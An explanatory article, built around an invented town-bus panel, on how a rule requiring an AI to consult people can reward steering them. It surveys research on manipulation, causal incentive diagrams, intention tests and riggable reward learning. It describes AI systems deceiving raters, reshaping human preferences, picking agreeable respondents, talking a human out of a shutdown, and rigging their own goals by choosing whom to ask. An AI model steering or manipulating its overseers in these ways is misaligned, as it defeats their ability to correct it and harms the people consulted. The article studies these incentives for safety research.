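# Incentives for an AI to steer the people it is required to consult

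## What a consultation requirement is and how it can reward steering

A consultation requirement is a standing rule in an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective or operation that requires it to seek people's input before it acts or settles on its aims. These people are called its respondents. Some AI safety researchers favour such rules because designers rarely specify exactly what they want. A system that has to keep asking gives people repeated chances to notice and correct a wrong aim.

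Designers commonly train or program an AI system to raise a score. If the score depends on what respondents say, the system can raise it by changing the answers it gets. Steering means changing the outcome of a consultation through whom, when or how the system asks, or by changing what respondents want. For example, the system can choose respondents who are likely to agree, or word the question to favour one answer. Steering need not be deliberate or hidden. Manipulation is steering that is also objectionable, for instance because it is covert or harmful, though definitions of manipulation differ.

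### Why make a system ask

Seth Herd's *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* describes a simple consultation requirement. DWIM stands for "do what I mean", and AGI for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. Herd's system takes instructions from one person or a small group, called the principal. It works out what the principal probably means, and checks with the principal before acting if it estimates that the consequences would pass a threshold the principal has set, or if it has conflicting readings of the request. The system may learn its principal's habits over time, but Herd would not relax the criteria for checking consequential plans by very much.

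Herd's case rests largely on the weakness of the alternative, in which a system infers people's values from their behaviour and acts on the inference. He considers this clumsier than asking, at least when a request is unclear and the stakes are high. He also doubts that the inferred values would be a good target even if the inference worked. People do not know what they want in the long run, so they cannot know what they would get from a machine that worked it out for them. A system that checks with them leaves them free to change their minds. Naming a person for the system to take instructions from is also far easier than specifying human flourishing for all time.

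Potham and Harms (2025) propose something close to this in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. Their system's only goal is to keep its principal able to guide and correct it, which includes seeking guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. In their example, a principal asks for maximum company profits, and the system first asks what period to consider, what limits apply to its methods, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders.

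In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still expects developers to build systems that follow instructions, but he now considers the approach harder than he once did. He describes "do what I mean and check" as useful but not foolproof, because the check depends on how well the system can predict the results of a request. A system devoted to its latest instruction also has a reason to resist the next one, so Herd would rank future instructions above the current one. He adds that designers might also need careful instructions to stop the system from coercing its principal into giving instructions. Once the system's aim depends on what someone will say, influencing that person becomes a way to achieve it.

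*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a 2025 critique, raises another difficulty, which is that clarifying answers come in ordinary language and are themselves ambiguous. The system must interpret them or ask again, and eventually it has to stop asking and act. Herd replied that he means only short-term intentions, the instruction as the person meant it. That makes the answers easier to interpret, but the system still decides when it has asked enough. A rule that a system must ask can therefore leave it a good deal of freedom over how it asks, which it can use to steer the people it consults.

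### An invented example: the bus panel

An AI system plans a town's buses, and the council scores it on passenger numbers. Frequent service along the main roads scores 10, while wide coverage, with less frequent service to the outlying streets, scores 4 (both scores are invented for this example). The council suspects that passenger numbers may be the wrong measure, so it adds a consultation requirement. A residents' panel must choose between the two plans, and the system must run the one the panel picks.

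In the language of machine learning the score is a reward, the number that training or planning pushes upward. A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that settles what the system does in each situation, and here the policy covers how it runs the consultation as well as how it runs the buses. If the panel picks frequent service with probability *p*, and the system spends *c* points on influencing the panel, the expected score (the average over both possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is

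10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − *c* = 4 + 6*p* − *c*.

| How the system consults | Probability of frequent service | Cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, neutral panel | 0.40 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Slanted wording | 0.55 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Panel of main-road riders | 0.80 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Persuasion campaign | 0.90 | 1 | 8.4 |

The system's objective contains no term for wording, recruitment or persuasion. Every form of steering still scores higher than asking neutrally, and the highest-scoring form involves no false statements. The advantage comes entirely from the 6-point gap between the two plans, which makes each extra percentage point of probability of getting the better-scoring plan worth 0.06 points. The campaign adds 50 percentage points, worth 3 points, so it would beat neutral asking if running it reduced the score by less than 3. To beat the hand-picked panel, it would have to reduce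 the score by less than 0.6.

Meanwhile, the safeguard is mostly lost, because a panel of main-road riders overrules the passenger count in favour of wide coverage two times in ten, while a neutral panel would do so six times in ten. The council's records would show a vote with either panel.

The table describes an incentive, which is a feature of the objective and the environment that makes some behaviour score higher. A planner can have this incentive without the ability to act on it. For example, a crude planner that posts the same form to the same addresses every year has the same objective but cannot find out how main-road riders vote. A system can also steer without intending to, that is, without any process of planning around the effect on the panel. If the council tries out twenty versions of the planner and keeps the highest scorer, it may well keep one that happens to recruit its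 panel at main-road bus stops.

### Permission, rating, evidence

The panel's answer in the bus example works as permission. The system has its own score for each plan, and the panel decides which plan it may run. The simplest version has one proposed action and two possible answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot that defers to a human who either switches it off or lets it go ahead. That robot aims to maximise the human's own utility, so it gains nothing from a yes that leaves the human worse off. If it had a separate score, like the bus planner's, a yes would be worth the full difference between acting and shutting down, and the robot would have a reason to seek one. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, writes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that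 an AI facing shutdown could disable the button or talk the human out of pressing it. A rule that protects only the button doesn't prevent the AI from persuading the human.

An answer can also be a rating, which supplies the score itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, works roughly this way. People rate a system's responses, developers fit a reward function to the ratings, and further training makes the system better at earning that reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters can mistakenly approve of unhelpful actions, which gives the system an incentive to deceive them. An authoritative tone may be one example. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the possibility that chatbots often sound sure of themselves when they are wrong because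 confident language persuades raters.

If the council scored its planner on the panel's satisfaction instead of passenger numbers, frequent service would lose its built-in advantage. The planner would instead gain from anything that raises ratings, such as recruiting cheerful respondents, surveying in good weather or lowering expectations beforehand. When a panel's answers grant permission, an auditor can look for a bias towards the option that scores best for the system. But if the answers are ratings, the system may not favour any option, and the warning sign is approval that rises while the service stays the same.

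The remaining possibility is that an answer serves as evidence about a goal the system cannot see. Assistance games are based on this idea. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed them as a formal account of alignment in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant of this kind to help people build houses in Minecraft. In one case it built the walls too tall, the human broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the other excess blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true goal and not on the feedback.

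A change to the bus example shows why this can work. Suppose one of the two plans is better for residents, with probability 0.40 that it is frequent service and 0.60 that it is wide coverage. The planner scores 10 for running the better plan and 0 for running the other. A neutral panel always identifies the better plan, so the planner scores 10 by asking it. Main-road riders always choose frequent service when it is better and two times in three when it is not, so they choose it with probability 0.80, as before. If they choose wide coverage, the planner knows that plan is better. If they choose frequent service, each plan is equally likely to be better, and the planner can only guess. Its expected score is therefore 10 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 6. It would also expect 6 if it asked nobody and ran wide coverage, so asking the hand-picked panel does not raise its expected score.

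That result depends on the planner correctly predicting how main-road riders answer. If it treated them as impartial, it would expect 10 from either panel and have no reason to prefer the neutral one. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider an accurate model of human behaviour essential.

The goal must also stay fixed while the system asks about it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) assume this in their model in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, where the user's intent exists from the start and answers only reveal it. If the objective is instead to satisfy whatever people want once the consultation is over, their answers define the goal rather than provide evidence of it. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* states that an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences, and able to alter those preferences by changing the humans, should be expected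 to alter them. A bus planner in this position would gain by persuading residents to want whichever network is easiest to run well.

Another drawback of treating answers as evidence is that asking becomes optional. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its action by enough to outweigh the burden of asking and answering. In a household planning test with a language model playing the user, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a system specially trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed an assistant that always asked. But when users could easily correct it afterwards, it often concluded that asking first brought no benefit. Ordinary reasoning agents in the same study asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. A system that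 asks only when it expects to learn something will stop asking once it is confident, even if it is wrong. A consultation requirement exists to make it ask in that case. If the system must then obey an answer it believes is mistaken, the answer again serves as permission, and the incentive to steer can return.

### When steering becomes manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. On their account, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Causal diagrams make this more precise with the concept of an instrumental control incentive. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since a system may have had too little data or training to act on it. In principle, a system could also manipulate people without an incentive, because one with random settings might do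 so by chance. Carroll and colleagues tie incentives to ability more closely than the bus example did. A system whose outputs hardly affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that plans over a long period has more opportunities to do so.

They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they hold designers responsible regardless. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one approach they discuss is testing whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change. If the planner reliably dropped the slanted wording once it began to push residents towards wide coverage, it would look as though the planner had been choosing the wording for its effect on the vote.

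Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this view, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they do not. The idea is awkward to apply to cases like the hand-picked bus panel, where each rider may understand the question perfectly and answer it honestly without knowing that the planner passed over the outlying streets.

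Harm is the most contentious of the four because it has to be judged against a baseline. People's views change without any AI involved, often for the better, so the respondents' starting opinions make a poor baseline. How their opinions would have changed without the system is a more promising one, but somebody still has to decide what "without the system" means and which changes count as bad.

Some researchers avoid that argument by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think this goes too far, since almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and some are useful only because they do. They give the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises, which is designed to have an incentive to change the student's beliefs. Byrnes writes that even straightforwardly true information can change what a person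 wants, and that he knows of no principled line between counsel and manipulation. People tend to call an interaction counsel when it seems good to them and manipulation when it seems bad.

Suppose the planner in the bus panel example truthfully tells residents that wide coverage would mean one bus an hour, and the probability of frequent service rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The expected score rises from 6.4 to 7.3, just as it did with the slanted wording. Yet residents who change their minds on learning this fact are using the consultation as intended, and a planner that withheld it to keep their answers from changing would be serving them badly.

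True statements can also steer people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a flight by talking about recent, real plane crashes. The planner could do the same by reporting the hourly bus and leaving out the estates that would lose their service under the other plan. Every sentence in its leaflet would be accurate. To tell that leaflet from an honest one, a designer has to find out how the planner chose its facts, and whether it would have chosen the same ones if they had moved the vote the other way.

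## Finding the incentive with a causal diagram

The bus planner's incentives followed from invented scores. A designer seldom has real scores before a system runs, but usually knows roughly what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use that knowledge to draw the decision problem as a graph, then follow the arrows to find the variables a system could gain by influencing.

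### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for its score, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means the system has the value of the variable it comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as rectangles, scores as octagons and other variables as circles, but a written list of arrows works just as well.

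The procedure has four steps:

1. List the variables that matter, including any that the system ought to leave alone, such as people's opinions.
2. Mark the system's decision and its score.
3. Draw an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and from everything the system can observe to its decision.
4. For each variable, look for a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) from the decision through that variable to the score.

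If a variable lies on such a path, the system may be able to raise its score by influencing it.

Everitt and colleagues apply this method to an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user and scores a point for each click. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the algorithm uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the later opinions.

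One path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the clicks, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user may click more predictably, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would help the algorithm get clicks. No path runs from the posts to the original opinions or to the model of them, so the algorithm has no incentive to change either. Everitt and colleagues also propose a redesign that scores the algorithm on predicted clicks instead of real ones, which removes the path through opinions.

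### What a path proves

The diagram alone contains no quantities. To define an incentive exactly, Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, which adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function takes the variables with arrows into that node, plus a random background term, and returns the node's value. The background terms are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness. The decision gets a function only when the system adopts a policy.

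Keeping chance separate lets us ask what would have happened in exactly the same circumstances if one thing had been different. Let *D* be the decision, *X* the variable of interest and *U* the total score. *X*<sub>*d*</sub> is the value *X* would have taken if the system had chosen *d*. *U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> is the score if *X* took that value while the system's actual decision still affected everything else. This is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through *X* and one that affects it in every other way.

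The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, given what it observes, every optimal policy has some alternative decision *d* for which

E[*U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub>] ≠ E[*U*],

where E is the expected value. In words, giving *X* the value it would have had under another decision changes the expected score. The incentive is instrumental because *X* serves as a means of scoring.

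Of the planner's four ways of consulting in the bus example, the hand-picked panel has the highest expected score, 8.8. Let *X* be the panel's verdict and *d* the neutral consultation. The verdict would then favour frequent service with probability 0.40, and the expected score would drop to 6.4. Because the score changes, the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict. Now let *X* be the views residents held before the consultation. No way of consulting changes those views, so the expected score stays at 8.8 whatever *d* is, and the planner has no such incentive on them.

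Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive.

The first half of the proof covers the case where no path runs from the decision through *X* to the score. Either the decision cannot reach *X*, so *X* has the same value whatever the system does, or *X* cannot reach the score, so changing *X* does not change the score. In both cases the two expected values are equal, whatever functions the designer chooses.

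Now suppose there is a path. One simple model with the incentive is enough for the proof. In it, every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The score therefore equals the decision, and the optimal decision is 1. If *X* took the value it would have had under decision 0, the variables after it would copy that 0, and the expected score would be 0 instead of 1. So the system has an incentive on *X*.

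If the arrows are right, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If both bus plans had scored 7, the planner would have had no incentive to steer the panel's vote, yet a designer who did not know the scores would have drawn the same diagram.

Under an older concept, a variable has value of control if the system could score higher by setting it freely. On the diagram, this requires only a path from the variable to the score, after the designer deletes arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve it. The path need not start at the decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that this concept overstates what drives a system's behaviour. By this test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though it has no way to do so. In the recommendation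 diagram, every node except the decision has value of control, including the original opinions.

That makes it a poor guide to what a system will do, but it is still useful for deciding what to protect. It identifies the variables a system would exploit if it gained access to them, and that access can change after the designer has drawn the diagram.

### The bus consultation as a diagram

In the bus example, the decision is how to run the consultation. It settles who sits on the panel, how the question is worded and what information the panel receives. Three routes lead from it to the score:

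- consultation → selection of respondents → panel's views → verdict → adopted plan → score
- consultation → information supplied → panel's views → verdict → adopted plan → score
- consultation → wording → verdict → adopted plan → score

Wording has its own arrow to the verdict because a slanted question can change people's answers without changing their views. The residents' existing views also affect the panel's views, but no arrow leads into the existing views. The diagram omits the cost of a persuasion campaign. Including it would add an arrow from information straight to the score.

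The table shows where the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive under this design and two alternatives.

| Variable | Planner picks the panel | Town clerk picks the panel | Separate system, scored on returned forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of respondents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information supplied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Residents' existing views | No | No | No |
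| Panel's views | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopted plan | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second design, the town clerk draws the panel by lot. This removes the arrow from the consultation to the selection, and so removes the incentive on selection. The other two routes to the verdict remain, and the planner's best option is now the persuasion campaign, with an expected score of 8.4. Selection still has value of control, because the planner would score higher if it could choose the panel. The council therefore has to check that the planner cannot influence the draw, for example by supplying the clerk's address list.

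In the third design, a separate system runs the consultation, and the council scores it only on how many forms come back by the deadline. Suppose this number depends only on whom the system asks. The panel's verdict still decides which plan the town adopts, but neither the verdict nor the plan affects this system's score, so it has no incentive to influence either. It also has no incentive to inform the panel properly, so the council would have to specify the leaflet itself or find some other way to reward a good one.

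The council could also keep the original planner and cut the arrow from the verdict to the plan. That would remove the planner's incentive to influence the verdict, but the panel would no longer decide anything.

### Why a binding verdict always lies on the path

The planner's verdict problem is hard to remove by design. A consultation binds the system only if the verdict affects what the system does. If the system's actions affect its score, as they normally do, there is a path from the verdict to the score. If the system has any part in asking the question or informing the panel, there is also a path from its decision to the verdict. Any consultation that meets these conditions has a path from the system's decision, through the verdict, to its score, however honestly the system runs it.

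The diagram does not distinguish honest informing from slanting, because truthfully telling residents about the hourly bus and slanting the question both raise the planner's expected score through the verdict. Adding detail to the diagram does not solve this by itself. If a designer split the panel's views into "understands the plans" and "has a false impression of the plans", each would lie on a path from the leaflet to the score, and the criterion would pick out both. The designer would still have to decide which paths are legitimate, and path-specific objectives, a proposed remedy, depend on that decision.

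A planner can have an incentive on the verdict even when neutral asking earns it the highest score. In the evidence version of the bus example, the planner scores only if it runs the plan that is better for residents. Its choice of consultation and its rule for acting on the answer can be drawn as a single decision in the diagram. The verdict lies on the path from that decision to the score, just as before. The optimal policy is to ask a neutral panel and do as it says, which scores 10. If the verdict were the one main-road riders would have given, the expected score would drop to 6, so by the definition the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict. In this case, though, the planner raises its score by getting a correct answer.

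In the permission version, the planner scores higher if the panel gives a particular answer. The two diagrams have the same path through the verdict, so the designer has to look at how the score depends on the answer. One check is to suppose that the panel changes its mind, for a good reason, and now prefers wide coverage. If the planner's expected score falls as a result, the score favours one answer over the other. In the evidence version it would not fall, because the planner would still learn which plan was better.

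### Strength, missing arrows and later decisions

A path in the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. In the original bus example, slanted wording gains the planner 0.9 points over asking neutrally and picking the panel gains it 2.4, but the table marks both "yes". A council that could afford to fix only one would need estimates of how much each changes the vote and how much the vote changes the score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also consider it a strength that the method gives definite results without such numbers.

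The method also depends on knowing the causal structure. Suppose the clerk draws the panel by lot but the planner books the room. If the planner chooses a hall beside the main road on a weekday evening, the people who turn up may be much the same as those it would have picked. A diagram without an arrow from the venue to attendance would wrongly show no incentive to influence who responds. Everitt and colleagues point out that many causal relationships are easier to know because they follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective. That helps with the arrow from plan to score, since the council drew up the scoring, but less with what influences a panel. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram.

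The theorem covers one decision by one system, but a real planner might recruit its panel in March and write the question in May. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The designer can treat the whole strategy as a single decision, as the bus diagram does, but this works only when there is a single agent, and the diagram no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. Alternatively, the designer can analyse one decision at a time and assume that the others follow fixed policies. For the March decision, this means assuming that the planner will write the same question whatever panel it recruits, although a capable planner would probably tailor the question to the panel.

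The criterion can also miss an incentive when another part of the system learns. In an actor-critic design, common in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them by predicting the reward they will bring. The later state of the world is not on the path from the action to the critic's prediction, so the single-decision definition finds no incentive to control that state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control it.

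Suppose a bus planner is scored by a model that predicts passenger numbers for each possible consultation. The panel votes after the model makes its prediction, so the verdict is not on the causal path from the planner's choice to its score. But if the model has learned from past consultations that panels of main-road riders lead to full buses, the planner will still recruit such a panel. A designer who looked only at the planner's own diagram would miss this.

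Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest that the single-decision criterion is appropriate when no other mechanism adapts to the hypothetical change it relies on. They also report that a complete graphical test for value of information, meaning whether an agent would gain by knowing a variable before it acts, exists for a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough about the earlier ones. They leave the wider extension to several decisions and several agents to future work.

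### Side effects and intentions

Instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects, so they miss steering that is not deliberate. For example, if main-road riders reply fastest, the separate system that the council scores on returned forms will fill its panel with them, and the panel will favour frequent service much as the hand-picked one did. The system will have steered the consultation even though it gains nothing from that verdict and has no incentive on it. Carey and colleagues also warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

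*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, to cover these cases. It applies when a system tends to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the system score well or is only a side effect. The thesis gives graphical criteria for ruling out incentives in problems with a single decision. To judge whether a consultation will be fair, an auditor needs to check for side effects as well as for any gain to the system from making it unfair.

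Intention is narrower than impact. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it using the same structural models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knows the fire will.

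By this definition, a planner that recruits main-road riders to win a vote for frequent service intends that result, because it would have no reason to prefer those riders if a neutral panel were certain to vote the same way. The full definition also covers outcomes that matter only in combination. It applies separately to different circumstances, so if a neutral panel would have chosen frequent service anyway, the planner has not intentionally caused the vote on that occasion. Intention also depends on what the agent believes, so a planner whose model of the town contains no link between where people live and how they vote cannot intend to win the vote by choosing where to recruit.

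Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a path from the decision through the variable to the score. The diagram can rule both out but cannot distinguish between them. An incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain from, whereas intention depends on an agent's reasons for the policy it actually follows, so finding an intention requires evidence about the particular system.

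They propose to get that evidence by fixing an outcome in advance and seeing whether the system behaves differently. One of their cases is a program that others had trained to play the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour, which suggests that it had intended to get them.

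Ward and colleagues also applied their behavioural test for intention to GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Under the test, this change means GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance sent. In theory, the test matches their original definition of intention only if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close to meeting these conditions, which is a generous assumption for a language model.

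One of the paper's examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. GPT-4 may instead have refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. A test of the bus planner could have the same problem. If the planner stops slanting the question after being told that the vote is already settled, it may have lost its reason to slant it, or it may have reacted to something else in the message.

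## Choosing whom to ask, and when

A bus planner that picks its own panel can sway one vote. When the answers also determine a system's goal, its choice of respondents can change that goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Developers usually collect feedback first and train on it afterwards. An agent that learns and maximises at the same time can influence the feedback, and it scores higher if the feedback gives it a goal that is easy to achieve.

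### The child who asks one parent

The running example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, treats the answer as final, and then pursues whichever reward function the parent named. The banker's reward function, *R*<sub>B</sub>, is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10. The doctor's, *R*<sub>D</sub>, gives 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, because that gets it 10 instead of 1. The child has in effect chosen its own career, even though its mother answers honestly and it does as she says.

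How much the choice of parent matters depends on the child's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it asks.

| The child's prior | Average goal if it asks its mother | Average goal if it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half *R*<sub>B</sub>, half *R*<sub>D</sub> | Half *R*<sub>B</sub>, half *R*<sub>D</sub> | Uninfluenceable |
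| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half *R*<sub>B</sub>, half *R*<sub>D</sub> | Half *R*<sub>B</sub>, half *R*<sub>D</sub> | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | *R*<sub>B</sub> | *R*<sub>D</sub> | Riggable |

To define the three terms, let *h* be a complete history, which is everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. A learning process *ρ* is a rule that gives each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) once the history is complete. Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives the expected reward function:

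*e*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) *R*.

Now let *π* be the agent's policy, *ξ* its prior and *h*<sub>*m*</sub> the history so far. The process is unriggable if, for every *h*<sub>*m*</sub>, the sum

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *h*<sub>*m*</sub>, *π*, *ξ*) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy. In words, nothing the agent does changes the goal it should expect to end up with. If some policy does change it, the process is riggable.

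Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule *η* that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment *μ* alone, such that

*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*).

The facts about the environment then determine the goal, and the agent's history only helps it infer those facts. When both parents would say the same thing, *η* makes that the goal.

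No such rule exists when all four combinations are equally likely. In one combination, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother, it becomes certain of *R*<sub>B</sub>, so *η* would have to give *R*<sub>B</sub> probability 1 in this case. If it asks its father, it becomes certain of *R*<sub>D</sub>, so *η* would also have to give *R*<sub>B</sub> probability 0, which is a contradiction. The child's goal therefore depends on which parent it asks, even though both are equally likely to name the easy career.

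The child uses the same rule in every row of the table, so a designer cannot classify a learning process from its code alone. The classification also depends on what the agent can do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading means tampering with one's own reward) discusses a bot that asks users for a password and earns reward when they enter it correctly. The process is unriggable if the bot can send only one fixed message, but it becomes riggable if the bot can send any message, because it can then tell users the password.

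### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what can go wrong with an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. If it plays white, it scores a point when white wins, and if it plays black, it scores a point when white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white scores when white does not win, and an agent playing black scores when white wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to swap the reward functions and then lose deliberately.

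Something similar could happen to the bus planner. Suppose it can consult either of two neighbourhoods, each of which chooses frequent service in half of all years. One tends to choose it when fuel is cheap, the other when fuel is expensive. If frequent service is easier to run when fuel is cheap, the planner gains by consulting the first neighbourhood, which tends to choose it in those years. An auditor who compared only how often each neighbourhood chose frequent service would find no difference.

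Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable one. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. However, the matching process may have odd goals that nobody intended. For the child with four equally likely combinations, it assigns 1½*R*<sub>B</sub> − ½*R*<sub>D</sub> when both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of *R*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> when they would disagree. Averaging those two gives *R*<sub>B</sub>, which is the child's expected reward function after its mother says "banker".

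### Paying to be told the easier goal

When a process is riggable, an agent may give up reward that it could have had whichever goal it ends up with. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now takes away 1 point under either goal.

| Goal | Score if the child asks its mother | Score if the child asks its father |
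|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both rows. But the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so it compares 9, for asking its mother and becoming a banker, with 1, for asking its father and becoming a doctor. It therefore asks its mother, and would do so until the penalty exceeded 9. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that another policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the process could have produced.

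They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. Every riggable process has a relabelling of the reward functions that preserves their weighted averages and makes the best policy do it. The proof builds a version of the table above. A riggable process has a point at which two actions lead to different expected goals. The relabelling makes every goal worth 1 point less after the first action than after the second. The goal produced by the first action scores 1 after that action, and the goal produced by the second scores 0 after the second. The agent therefore takes the first action, even though the second is better for both goals.

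The theorem implies that a modest penalty for consulting a favoured respondent may fail to change the system's choice, because the penalty has to exceed the gap between the goals. It doesn't imply that every riggable consultation wastes reward, since the actual goals may not have the values that the relabelling requires.

### What trained agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one step from where the agent starts, and the mother is two steps away. Every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits settles its goal, and until then its goal is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

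The agent was trained by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and each set-up was run 1,000 times. A second agent, trained for comparison, treats the answer the mother would give as correct and pursues it whether or not it has asked her. This counterfactual design has its own section below. Each agent's true score is its score under the goal the mother would name.

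| Prior | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Score by its own goal | True score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

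In the first set-up, visiting the mother is pointless because the agent's prior already includes her answer. But the banker's goal counts in full only after the mother has named it, so the agent takes four extra steps to get her to do that. To an observer, the agent would seem to be conscientiously checking before it acts.

If both parents would say "doctor", the agent scores higher by asking neither and staying officially uncertain. It can then take the money, which counts at half its value and earns 4.9 after the penalty for one step. Visiting the father would commit the agent to medicine and leave it with at most 0.7. Taking the money achieves nothing towards the goal both parents would have named, and it still incurs the step penalty.

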